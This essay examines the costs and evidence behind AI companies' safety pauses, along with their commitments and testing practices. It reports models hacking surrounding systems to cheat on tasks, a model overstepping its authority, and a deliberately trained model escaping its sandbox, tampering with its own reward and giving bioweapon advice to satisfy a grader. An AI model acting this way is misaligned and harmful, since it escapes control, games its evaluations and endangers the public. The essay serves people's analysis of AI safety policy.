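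Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $260 million in sales, unless customers bought more later. That is a large sum for two weeks of safety work, but less than 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue.

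Releasing too early can also cost a developer money. In its prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), the company warns that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". A developer therefore has some financial reason to wait, even if it ignores the harm to everyone else.

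### How much risk did the pauses remove?

Nobody knows how much the pauses reduced the risk of catastrophe. Neither company's account of its August measures includes an estimate of that risk before and after them.

At the rate in the earlier example based on American incomes, a two-week delay breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by only about 0.001 percentage points. No existing test can detect such a small change, so the companies' evidence is about how their models behave and how secure their systems are.

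OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks that a model could be tempted to cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for this large improvement, so the two-week pause may have contributed little. Astra's perfect score also can't rule out rare failures, because a model that passes all n tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The improvement also did not carry over reliably to the next version, GPT-6.1, which OpenAI cancelled partly because it overstepped its authority.

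Anthropic has better evidence that its April freeze dealt with a real cause of danger. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved far less badly.

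Based on the experiment, repairing faulty environments probably prevents some dangerous behaviour. But the experiment can't show how much the month-long freeze prevented, because its model trained on environments chosen for their flaws. Anthropic flagged only somewhat over a tenth of the environments in its ordinary mix. Some faulty environments also stayed in use after the freeze because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about them.

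In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not shown misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. If Anthropic couldn't find the problem with the old checks, it also couldn't use them to measure how much a pause had reduced it.

### Promises and conduct

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and replaced it with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay on the website Tech Trenches. The company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise, according to the essay. A pause had become far more expensive for its owners by June 2026, when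 investors valued the company at $965 billion (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

That June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow down, but said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Its reasons, as Fudan University summarises them, are the usual ones against slowing down alone. They are reasonable objections to a long pause by one company, but weak ones to spending two weeks repairing a faulty sandbox.

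Anthropic has been more cautious than the loss of the promise might suggest, since it froze its environments and paused some of its training after February. But the company chose these partial measures itself, whereas the old promise covered all development and would have applied when stopping was most expensive. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. He also thinks the company is understating how much it would give up for safety because investors are reading.

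OpenAI has made stricter promises over time. In *Path to Astra*, it committed to slowing down when its protections are insufficient, and later in September it said that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs. It kept the first commitment within weeks by pausing its most capable models, but OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough to resume. Requiring safety cases would be a stronger check if someone outside the company could reject them.

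### Shorter tests before launch

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

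In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster, which may be true of tests that a computer can run thousands of times in parallel. But one person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing, so a week of testing could miss similar abilities in a newer model.

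Faster development could make this worse even without unreasonable deadlines. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### What people in the industry want delay for

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

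The letter's signatories want the option to "buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They argue that nobody yet has the technical means or the institutions to slow the whole industry deliberately, and they ask the government to support an international effort to create them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for preparation for a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. Someone who thinks a pause would be premature could therefore consistently sign the letter.

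Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei argued for an extra year or two in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, about 33 to 66 times as long as OpenAI's pause that month. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it wants the rest of the slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

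The Trump administration worries more about falling behind competitors, and a delay of a year or two would exceed the lead that American companies are thought to have over Chinese ones. Yet the government has itself delayed individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. These forced delays were comparable in length to the pauses the companies later chose.
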